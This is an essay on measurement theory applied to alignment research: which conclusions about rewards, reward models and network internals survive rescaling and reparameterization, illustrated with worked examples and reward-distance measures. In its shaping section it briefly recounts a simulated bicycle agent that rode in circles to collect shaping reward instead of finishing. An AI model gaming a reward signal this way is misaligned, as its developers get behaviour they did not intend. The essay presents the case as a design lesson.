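# Which alignment measurements survive reparameterization and rescaling

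## What makes a measurement meaningful

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Researchers in the field put numbers on what a system values and how it produces its outputs. They write reward functions, which score a learning agent's situations and actions, train reward models to grade a chatbot's answers, and fit utilities (numerical degrees of preference) to a language model's choices. Inside the network, they compare weights, rank components by importance and look for directions that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Most of these numbers depend partly on a unit, zero point or set of internal coordinates that the researcher could have chosen differently without changing the system's behavior. Changing the unit is called rescaling, and changing the internal coordinates is called reparameterization. If such a change reverses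 a conclusion about an AI system, the conclusion was at least partly about the researcher's choice.

Physicists, psychologists and statisticians have argued about this problem for more than a century in the field of measurement theory, and their standard example is temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30 degrees, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. The same two temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees in Fahrenheit, a ratio of about 1.63. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the ratio is 1.10.

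The ratio of two temperature differences is the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give the example of three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit. The maximum rises by 19 degrees and then by 20, a ratio of 0.95, and converting to Celsius gives the same ratio. Subtraction cancels the offset between the two scales' zero points, and division cancels the conversion factor between their units.

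### Scale types

The psychologist S. S. Stevens turned this observation into a general scheme. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation, without agreeing. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave them equally useful.

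| Scale | Changes it admits | Example | A claim that survives | A claim that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts | These are two different players | This player ranks above that one |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | This mineral is harder than that one | These two gaps in hardness are equal |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Celsius, calendar dates | The second rise was larger than the first | Today is twice as hot as yesterday |
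| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, mass, Kelvin | This rod is twice as long as that one | The length is more than 10 (no unit given) |

The interval row matters most for what follows. The changes it allows are called positive affine transformations. Scales further down the table allow fewer changes and support more claims.

Ignoring the scale type can reverse a result. Suppose a test establishes only the order of pupils' ability. Two pupils in one class score 0 and 9, and two in another class both score 4, so the first class has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. Taking square roots keeps every pupil in the same order, but the second class now has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) describes a practical case in which boys might significantly outperform girls on the original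 scores of a mathematics test but not on the squared scores, with no basis for calling either set of scores the right one.

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. A meaningful statement in this sense can still be false. The rule applies to whole statements, not to operations such as addition. On an interval scale, the claim that January was on average warmer than February is meaningful, although computing an average involves adding temperatures. The claim that two days' temperatures sum to more than a third day's is not meaningful, because subtracting one degree from every reading can change whether it is true. For example, 1 + 2 exceeds 2, but after the subtraction, 0 + 1 does not exceed 1.

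Naming the scale makes a failed statement true or false, but the statement still depends on the scale. Suppes and Zinnes call "Today's maximum in Fahrenheit was 1.10 times yesterday's" an empirical statement of a very special kind, because it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. If the choice weren't arbitrary, they argue, some meteorological experiment would distinguish the Fahrenheit scale from the Celsius one, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

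### The dispute over the rule

Stevens did not hold to the rule strictly. He granted that most psychological scales were ordinal, so means and standard deviations were not permissible under the rule, but that psychologists got fruitful results from them anyway. Others thought the rule was wrong. The most famous attack on it is Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), a two-page parable.

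In the parable, a retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician computes the mean of all the numbers in the machine (54.3), their standard deviation (16.0) and the mean of the 1,600 numbers that the freshmen bought (50.3). The freshman mean is 10 standard errors below the machine's, and a random draw would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred, whatever the distribution. The professor protests that football numbers can't be added because they are used only to tell players apart. The statistician answers that the numbers "don't remember where they came from" and invites him to draw samples. Out of more than a billion samples, only two have means as extreme. A calculation that is forbidden on nominal data has therefore led to the sensible conclusion that somebody tampered with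 the machine.

*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) generalizes the complaint, arguing that scale type depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows, and so is not an attribute of the data. In one example, the organizers of a reception gave guests numbered tickets in order of arrival and then drew number 126 in a raffle. One guest checked whether she had won, which uses the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which uses it as a count. The paper also takes up an objection from the statistician John Tukey. An instrument with small calibration errors does not strictly give an interval scale, but treating its readings as only a ranking would discard most of the information in them.

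Zand Scholten and Borsboom defend the rule, and their analysis of the parable seems right. The statistician draws a conclusion about the machine, not the players. Machines can be more or less biased toward low numbers, and mixing the output of two machines gives a bias halfway between theirs, which is enough structure for an interval scale. The rule allows a test on means for that scale. The shirt numbers are nominal as labels for players and interval as evidence about the machine, and the argument uses them only as evidence about the machine. A forbidden calculation would refute the rule if it yielded a sensible conclusion about the same nominal property, and they challenge the rule's opponents to find such a calculation.

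On this reading, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both hold that the numbers alone do not determine a scale type, and that one has to know what the claim is about. Velleman and Wilkinson still use scale types, but they would have analysts explore the data freely first and then check whether the conclusion needs a kind of scale that the data could plausibly have. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, similarly allows more freedom in searching for patterns than in testing a model. He traces much of the dispute to a difference between two aims, modelling the relations between things and merely predicting. In AI, an engineer who uses an internal score only as an alarm, inside one fixed model, needs the alarm to go off at the right times, while someone who claims that the score shows how much the model values honesty needs a good deal more.

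A newer criticism is that Stevens's four categories are too coarse. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) argues this about the division between ordinal and interval scales. A researcher may know more than the order of a quantity's values but less than the size of the intervals between them, and may want to allow only those order-preserving changes that compress the upper end of the scale, such as taking square roots. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) replies that measurement theory allows this. The theory is an aid for working out the consequences of whichever changes a modeller permits, not a "normative straitjacket". It should be applied to AI systems in the same way, since Stevens's categories fit rewards and utilities fairly well but the inner workings of networks rather badly.

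### From thermometers to networks

Networks need a more general vocabulary. A frame is the choice of coordinates, units and zero point in which somebody writes a quantity down; Celsius and Fahrenheit are frames. A symmetry group is the set of all transformations of a given kind that preserve what matters, whether that is the weather, an agent's choices or a model's outputs. (In a group every change has an inverse that also belongs to the set. Larroulet Philippi's compressing changes do not form one, as Rizza notes, because squaring undoes the square root and stretches the upper end.)

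A quantity is invariant if every transformation in the group leaves it unchanged, as with the ratio of two temperature differences. It is covariant if it changes by a known rule, which lets us convert it between frames. A single temperature reading is covariant because multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A quantity is frame-dependent if it is neither invariant nor covariant, as with the ratio of two temperature readings. In Celsius, the ratios of 60 to 30 and 20 to 10 are both 2, but in Fahrenheit they are 1.63 and 1.36, so no rule converts a ratio of 2 from one scale to the other.

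Most of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same from one text to the next, whereas activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular text, including the residual stream. An engineer can sometimes rewrite the activations in new coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. This is called a function-preserving transformation,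 or in some papers a gauge transformation.

We can check whether a claim about a network depends on the frame in four steps. Suppose a toy network receives a number x, computes an internal activation h = 3x, and outputs 2h, which is 6x. Someone claims that its first weight is larger than its second.

1. Name the group. Here it consists of multiplying h by any positive number and dividing the second weight by the same number.
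2. Confirm that behaviour is preserved. Halving h makes the weights 1.5 and 4, and the output is still 6x.
3. Recompute the measurement. The weights were 3 and 2, and are now 1.5 and 4.
4. See whether the conclusion changes. It does: the second weight is now the larger.

The claim was about the frame. A different claim, that the network outputs zero when h is set to zero, passes the same test, but only because the group in step 1 doesn't allow adding a constant to h and correcting for it afterwards. If it did, we could add 5, which gives h = 3x + 5 and an output of 2h − 10. The output is still 6x, but setting the new h to zero gives −10. Replacing h with its average over many inputs would give the same output in both versions.

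Step 2 takes work in a real transformer because the operations between layers rule out many changes of coordinates that seem harmless in theory. The reliable check is to run the original and rewritten models on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Step 4 concerns the conclusion because a number can change without affecting the claim it supports. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the readings but not which day is warmer.

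### Why passing is not enough

A measurement that returned 7 for every model would be invariant under any group of transformations, but it would be useless. Suppes and Zinnes acknowledge in a footnote that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. Zand Scholten and Borsboom warn that a test's invariance under some set of changes does not establish that the data have the matching scale type. An invariant measurement therefore still needs separate evidence that it tracks the property in question.

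It is also possible to pass the test wrongly, usually without noticing, by choosing too large a group of transformations. Velleman and Wilkinson observe that a scale that keeps its meaning under more transformations in some sense conveys less information. Suppose one agent assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 10 to a bad, a middling and a good outcome, and another assigns 0, 9 and 10. If all order-preserving changes count as harmless, these are the same agent. But if both maximize expected utility, they choose differently between the middling outcome for certain and a coin flip between the good and bad ones. The flip has an expected utility of 5, so the first agent takes it and the second refuses. Treating them as the same agent hides a difference in how much risk each will take, which is among the things we would most like to know about a powerful system. Step 2 catches the mistake, provided that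 "behaviour" includes choices between gambles. For reward functions too, the right group depends on which behaviour has to stay fixed.

### One model rewritten, or two models

All of this concerns exact rewriting, where the same model is written in two frames and computes the same function in both. The engineer knows the transformation because she applied it, so any change in a measurement must come from the change of frame.

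Comparing two models that compute different functions is a separate problem, though people often confuse the two. No change of coordinates turns one separately trained model into another, so step 2 fails. Researchers can instead give both models the same inputs and estimate a map from one set of activations to the other. This is like having two thermometers with unlabeled scales. Someone can put both in the same rooms, record pairs of readings and fit a straight line. If both thermometers respond only to temperature, the line converts one scale into the other. If one also responds to humidity, the points scatter, and the amount of disagreement she finds depends on which curves she allows. With a flexible enough curve, she can match all the recorded readings and still be unable to predict how the thermometers will compare in another room.

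If an engineer can rewrite a model so that a number becomes ten times larger while every output stays the same, then a tenfold gap in that number between two models is not, by itself, evidence that they compute or value different things. A number that stays the same under every such rewriting can still measure one property in the first model and a different property in the second.

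## When two reward functions are the same

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step it takes an action a in state s and moves to a next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that move. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

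A delivery robot has three states: a depot, a shop and a farm. From the depot it can drive to the shop or the farm, and from either it can only drive back. It earns 1 for reaching the shop and 2 for getting back from the farm. The discount factor is 0.9 and the robot never stops. If it always goes to the shop, it earns 1 on every second step, starting with the first, so its return from the depot is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26. If it always goes to the farm, the 2 comes one step later and counts as 1.8, so its return is 1.8/(1 − 0.81), or 9.47, which makes the farm the better choice.

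### Scaling and potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies every policy's return by 5, so the policies stay in the same order. The factor has to be positive, since a negative one would reverse the order.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that a less obvious change to the reward, potential shaping, also preserves the optimal policies. Potential shaping assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Most of these additions cancel along a trajectory. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) in the first. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022, *Calculus on MDPs*). In an endless task with bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero,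 so every return from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for all policies because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

Here is the robot's reward after multiplying by 5 and shaping with potentials of 10 for the depot, 20 for the shop and 0 for the farm.

| Move | Original reward | Times 5 | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to shop | 1 | 5 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 13 |
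| Depot to farm | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11 | −11 |
| Farm to depot | 2 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 19 |

The robot still goes to the farm, although someone who looked only at the new rewards might conclude that it loves the shop and hates driving to the farm. The shop policy now returns 16.3 and the farm policy 37.4, which are five times the old returns, minus the depot's potential of 10. Returns are therefore covariant under these changes, and the order of the policies is invariant. The robot gets more reward for driving to the shop than for driving back from it, but how much more depends on the frame. The gap is 1 in the first frame and 24 in the second.

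Shaping began as a way to speed up learning with hints, but hints of the wrong form change behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides that present the 1999 paper, describes a cyclist who loses 1 per step and earns 100 at the goal. A trainer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. The cyclist now gains 2 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so riding back and forth forever beats finishing. This happened in 1998 to Randløv and Alstrøm's agent, which drove its bicycle in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the trainer instead gives the states along the road potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the cyclist loses 4 for a step back and gains nothing by riding back and forth.

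Potential shaping is also the only addition that is safe in general. For any other addition, there is some original reward and some environment in which no policy is best both before and after. Jenner and colleagues proved that it remains the only safe addition even if we know that certain moves are impossible, provided the agent can control which of the remaining next states it reaches. They explain the name by analogy with physics, where the energy needed to move through a force field with a potential depends only on the two end points, and they treat shaping as the equivalent of a gauge transformation.

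### A constant on every step

Adding the same constant to every reward in an endless discounted task doesn't change how policies rank, because it is a special case of shaping. For example, if every state has potential −10 and the discount is 0.9, the shaping term is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every move, so every return rises by 10.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is optimal when episodes can end at different times. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between a job that gives a reward of 5 after one step and a job that gives 6 after three steps, and the episode ends when the job is done. The second job is worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, so the agent takes the first. If we add 1 to the reward at every step, the first job is worth 6 and the second is worth 4.86 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 7.57. The agent now takes the second job because it collects the added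 reward for three steps instead of one.

The proof breaks down at the last step. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be 0 in terminal states, where an episode ends, and a constant potential of −10 violates that. We can repair the example by setting the terminal potential to 0, which makes the addition 1 on ordinary steps and 10 on the last one. The jobs are then worth 15 and 14.86, and the gap is 0.14 as before. (Reward models that grade a chatbot's answers leave a different constant free, one for each prompt, as the next section explains.)

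### Same best policy or same order

Whether two reward functions are "the same" depends on how much of the agent's behaviour has to match. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes there and nobody notices a problem. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state, instead of B.

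Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if we can turn one into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution. Redistribution is any change that keeps the expected reward of each action the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same effect as 2 and 2. Redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that can't happen.

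Having the same optimal policies is a weaker condition and leaves far more room to change the reward function, because one can lower the rewards of bad actions in many ways without making any of them the best. In all but trivially small environments, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. I think the full ranking is the better standard for claims about goals, since real training often stops short of the optimum and an agent may lose access to its first choice.

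### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

People often have to infer a reward function from data, such as an agent's behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) or a person's choices between pieces of behaviour. Even unlimited data is usually consistent with several reward functions, which is called partial identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how many fit each of the common kinds of data.

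| Unlimited data of this kind | Leaves these changes undetermined | Fixes the scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at the start; unreachable moves | Yes |
| Noisy choices between stretches of behaviour, noise level known | Impossible moves | Yes |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories, noise level known | Shaping with equal potential at all start states; unreachable moves | Yes |
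| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The same, plus positive scaling | No |
| Error-free choices between stretches of behaviour | Positive scaling; impossible moves; in some environments, any order-preserving change that keeps 0 at 0 | No |
| The policy of a noisily rational agent, noise level known | Shaping; redistribution | Yes |
| The full set of optimal policies | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | No |

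The row on gambles is the interval scale from measurement theory. Choices between gambles fix an agent's utilities up to a positive affine transformation, and when the utility is a return, such a transformation corresponds to scaling and shaping the reward. (Utilities fitted to a language model's choices raise the same issue and have their own section.)

Noisy choices reveal more about an agent's rewards than error-free ones, because the error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. In the usual model, a noisily rational agent makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. Its log-odds of choosing one action over another equal β times the difference in value, where β (the inverse of the temperature) is large for a careful agent and small for an erratic one. For the delivery robot, going to the farm is worth 0.8 more than going to the shop if it chooses optimally afterwards. With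 β = 1, it goes to the farm 69% of the time. If its rewards are multiplied by 5, the difference becomes 4 and it goes there 98% of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore recover the scale from the error rate, whereas a robot that never errs goes to the farm every time in both cases.

The observer does have to know β. The original rewards with β = 5 also produce 98%, and more observations of this kind will not distinguish a careful robot with small rewards from an erratic one with large rewards. A claim that one agent cares five times as much as another therefore depends on the assumption that the two are equally noisy. But Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the wrong temperature only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number, which preserves the order of the policies.

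It is also the only mistake about the agent that we can make with this model and still recover the full order of policies. If we only need the correct optimal policies, the model works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A model that assumes the agent is perfectly optimal leaves no room for mistakes. Humans fit none of these models exactly, so the "Yes" entries in the table are upper limits on what real data can show.

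Observing the same agent under different conditions can help identify its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. Demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. Roughly, this works because shaping terms depend on the discount factor, so a term that leaves behaviour unchanged at 0.9 changes it at 0.7.

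*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for two environments. Each environment has one unknown value per state, so |S| states give 2|S| unknowns, and the equations must determine all but one combination of them. With a single environment, one can still choose a representative reward by some rule, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares. This makes the estimate well defined, but the missing information comes from the rule rather than the agent.

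### Measuring the distance between rewards

The straight-line distance between two lists of rewards is nearly useless for measuring how far a trained reward function is from the intended one. The robot's original and rewritten rewards differ by 12, 10, 11 and 17 on the four moves, a distance of 25.6, yet they rank all policies identically. Lowering the reward for returning from the farm from 2 to 1 gives a distance of only 1, but it changes the best policy, because the farm is then worth 0.9 per round trip and the shop is worth 1.

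Researchers usually test a learned reward by training an agent on it and measuring how well the agent does by the true reward. This takes a lot of compute, and a poor result could come from either a bad reward or failed training. The result also gives little evidence about behaviour in any other environment. Three newer measures compare the reward functions directly, after removing differences that don't affect which policy is optimal.

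**EPIC** (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from Gleave and colleagues, first removes the shaping. It replaces each reward by

R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward of all moves)

where the averages run over actions and next states drawn at random from distributions that the researcher picks. To see why this works, suppose that somebody has shaped R with potentials whose average is m. The four terms change by

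- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

and these add up to zero. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), the Pearson distance. This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation ignores units and zero points, so EPIC is invariant to scaling as well as shaping.

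The EPIC distance also limits regret, the return an agent loses under one reward by following the policy that is best for the other. The regret is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward function and K depends on how well the sample covers the moves that the two best policies make. This bound holds under any transition probabilities with adequate coverage. According to the same paper, no distance can guarantee regret above zero in every environment, because all policies do equally well where actions have no effect.

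The averages in EPIC include moves that can't happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a learned reward function isn't trained on such moves and gives them more or less arbitrary values. They tested this in two simulated environments. In one, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They fitted a reward model well to a shaped version of the true reward, and agents trained on this model earned 12.0 per episode, against 9.6 for agents trained on the true reward itself. Yet the model's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about the same as an unrelated reward's. In the other environment, which simulated a robot arm, EPIC placed a model whose agents earned 33 slightly closer to the true reward than one whose agents earned 82.

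**DARD** (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), a replacement for EPIC, keeps EPIC's structure but draws next states from a model of the environment, so it evaluates rewards on moves that are possible or nearly so. It is invariant to shaping and scaling. It gave the well-fitted model in the bouncing-balls environment a distance of 0.03 and ranked the two robot-arm models correctly. It needs the environment to stay much the same, and it becomes sensitive to noise where all nearby moves earn almost equal rewards. The paper that introduced DARD gives no regret bound.

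*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes both. It objects to EPIC's bound because ‖R‖ can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same return. In the delivery robot example, adding shaping to the scaling by 5 makes ‖R‖ about 2.4 times as large as it is with scaling alone, measured over the four possible moves. This loosens the bound by the same factor, though shaping changes neither the EPIC distance nor any policy's regret.

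A counterexample to DARD uses a world in which three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions are both 0 on every possible move and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy is therefore equally good under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive because one of DARD's averages includes some impossible moves.

**STARC** (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove all three harmless changes, including redistribution. One version works as follows.

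1. Fix any policy, for instance choosing at random, and compute the value V(s) of each state, meaning the expected return from there under that policy.
2. Replace the reward of each action by its expected value of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′), which cancels shaping and redistribution.
3. Divide the result by its overall size, which cancels scaling.
4. Take the distance between the two standardized rewards.

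When the delivery robot chooses at random, step 2 gives −0.4 for driving to the shop, 0.4 for driving to the farm, and 0 for the two return trips, where it has no choice. The rewritten reward gives −2, 2, 0 and 0. Dividing each set of values by its size gives −0.71, 0.71, 0 and 0 for both, so the standardized distance between them is 0. The reward with 1 for returning from the farm becomes 0.71, −0.71, 0 and 0. Its distance from the original is 2, the largest possible value, or 1 if we halve it to get a scale from 0 to 1.

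A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also prove that the worst-case regret, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. Any other measure with both bounds is therefore within constant factors of the STARC distance.

Reward distances that agree up to constant factors can still differ in practice. In tests on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Measuring size and distance by sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one poor choice of these measures lowered the correlation for EPIC's standardization to 0.052. A reward distance of 0.3 therefore means little unless you know how it was computed.

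Estimating the distance can also introduce large errors. In a simulated robot-arm task too large for exact calculation, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original. They ranked the three rewards correctly, but 0.90 on its own would wrongly suggest that the original and its shaped copy had different goals.

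### What a distance shows about two agents' goals

A small, well-estimated STARC distance shows that two reward functions rank policies similarly in one environment with one discount factor. This claim is meaningful in the measurement-theory sense, and one would want to establish it before replacing an intended reward with a learned one.

The standardized distance doesn't show how much either agent cares or how much is at stake, because dividing each reward by its size discards both. With a reward of 1.12 for returning from the farm, our robot prefers the farm by 0.008 per round trip, and with 1.10 it prefers the shop by 0.01. The standardized distance between these two rewards is the maximum, although neither robot would lose much by going to the other place. All of these measures compare reward functions, so they describe two agents' goals only if the agents maximize those rewards.

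Changes in the environment are the more serious limit. Suppose a second robot has the original reward, plus a reward of 50 for driving directly from the farm to the shop, where there is no road. The STARC distance is 0, which is correct because the two robots behave identically. If a road is then built, the first robot continues as before, but the second starts driving from the farm to the shop at every opportunity. EPIC counts impossible moves, so its distance would have been above 0 even before the road was built. Counting these moves makes EPIC unreliable for learned rewards, but it is useful here, provided that the reward's values on them are meaningful.

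A change of discount can have the same effect. At 0.9, the original and rewritten rewards in the table above are equivalent. At 0.7, the original still favours the farm, by 1.4 to 1 per round trip, but the rewritten one favours the shop, by 5.3 to 3.3. Shaping designed for one discount leaves a remainder under another, equal to the difference between the discounts times the potential of the state the agent enters. Here that is a bonus of 4 for reaching the shop, 2 for the depot and nothing for the farm. If the potentials are large enough, even a tiny change of discount can leave a remainder that outweighs the real reward.

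Skalse and Abate prove a general version for all the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour equally well in one environment, under any of the standard models. If the transition probabilities differ at all in a second environment, some of those reward functions are at the maximum STARC distance from each other there. The same holds for a different discount, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next.

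This is a worst case, and a learning method that favours simple rewards may do much better. The result about transition probabilities also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, redistribution cannot change it, but the problem with the discount remains.

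## Comparing the scores of reward models

There is no formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers can't write the rewards by hand, as somebody did for the delivery robot. Instead, they train a reward model, which is usually a language model adapted to read a prompt x and a response y and output a single number, r(x, y). It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair labeled to show which response a human rater preferred.

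The standard training method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible by adjusting the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred response in each pair and y⁻ is the other.

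Now add a number c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x. The difference becomes (r(x, y⁺) + c(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + c(x)), and c(x) cancels. The loss stays the same, and so does pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the raters' order. The number c(x), called a prompt offset, can be different for every prompt. A reward model could give every answer about cookery 100 points more than every answer about law, and the training loss would be no worse. (This is potential shaping in a task with one step, where the prompt has potential −c(x) and the end has potential 0.)

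The loss does fix the scale, for the same reason that a noisy agent's choices do, so the unit depends on how consistent the raters are. If one company's raters are more consistent than another's, its reward model will learn larger gaps in score for the same differences in quality. Researchers use a closely related statistical model to fit utilities to language models' own choices, and those utilities have a similar problem with units.

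### Training with a KL penalty

Developers then train a language model, the policy π, to produce responses that score well. To stop it from drifting into strange text that happens to get high scores, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, the reference model π_ref. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 only if the two are identical. For a single prompt, the aim is to maximize

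Σ π(y) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy as follows.

1. Take out the factor −β. The objective becomes −β Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(x, y)/β].
2. Write r(x, y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(x, y)/β). The bracket is now the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y) exp(r(x, y)/β).
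3. The products π_ref(y) exp(r(x, y)/β) don't add up to 1. Divide them by their sum, Z(x), to get a proper probability distribution π*.
4. The objective is now −β times the KL divergence of π from π*, plus β log Z(x). The policy affects only the first term, which is never above 0 and reaches 0 only when π = π*.

The best policy is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A prompt offset multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the policy doesn't change. Multiplying all scores by k turns r/β into kr/β, which has the same effect as dividing β by k. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a 50% chance each, their scores are 2 and 1, and β is 1. The best policy picks the first response 73% of the time. It still does with scores of 102 and 101. With scores of 4 and 2, it picks the first response 88% of the time, as it would with the original scores and a β of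 0.5.

If someone trains with two reward models at the same β and one policy moves further from the reference, the cause may be only a difference in units. Training with each reward model at several values of β is safer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the freedom in the offset to practical use. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x)

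Z(x) is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible response. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt offset and drops out of the Bradley–Terry loss. The remaining terms contain only the probabilities of the two language models, so developers can train the policy directly on the raters' pairs without a separate reward model.

The policy's implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all the reward functions that differ only by prompt offsets, exactly one has this form. This choice fixes the numbers, but the reference model determines the zero point, because a response gets 0 if training left its probability unchanged. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, so the gap is still 1. But we can't tell which response is better by comparing an implicit reward of 0.38 here with one of 0.2 on another prompt.

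Many other training methods have the same freedom. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, rewrote preference-training objectives in a standard form, which removes the offset by making the scores for each prompt sum to 0. He found that ten of the 33 methods he examined, including DPO, have the same objective. GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, has a different objective. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the scale as well as the offset, but the gap between two responses' scores then depends on the rest of the group. Scores of 2 and 1 become 2 apart if they are the only scores in the group, but only 0.19 apart if the group also contains scores of 9 and −6.

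### Which changes each use tolerates

Whether a difference between two scores is meaningful depends on what somebody will do with them.

| Use of the scores | Changes that leave the result the same |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Any strictly increasing function, which can differ by prompt |
| Best-of-n: sample n responses to a prompt and return the highest-scoring one | Any strictly increasing function, which can differ by prompt |
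| GRPO's standardized scores | Any positive affine transformation, which can differ by prompt |
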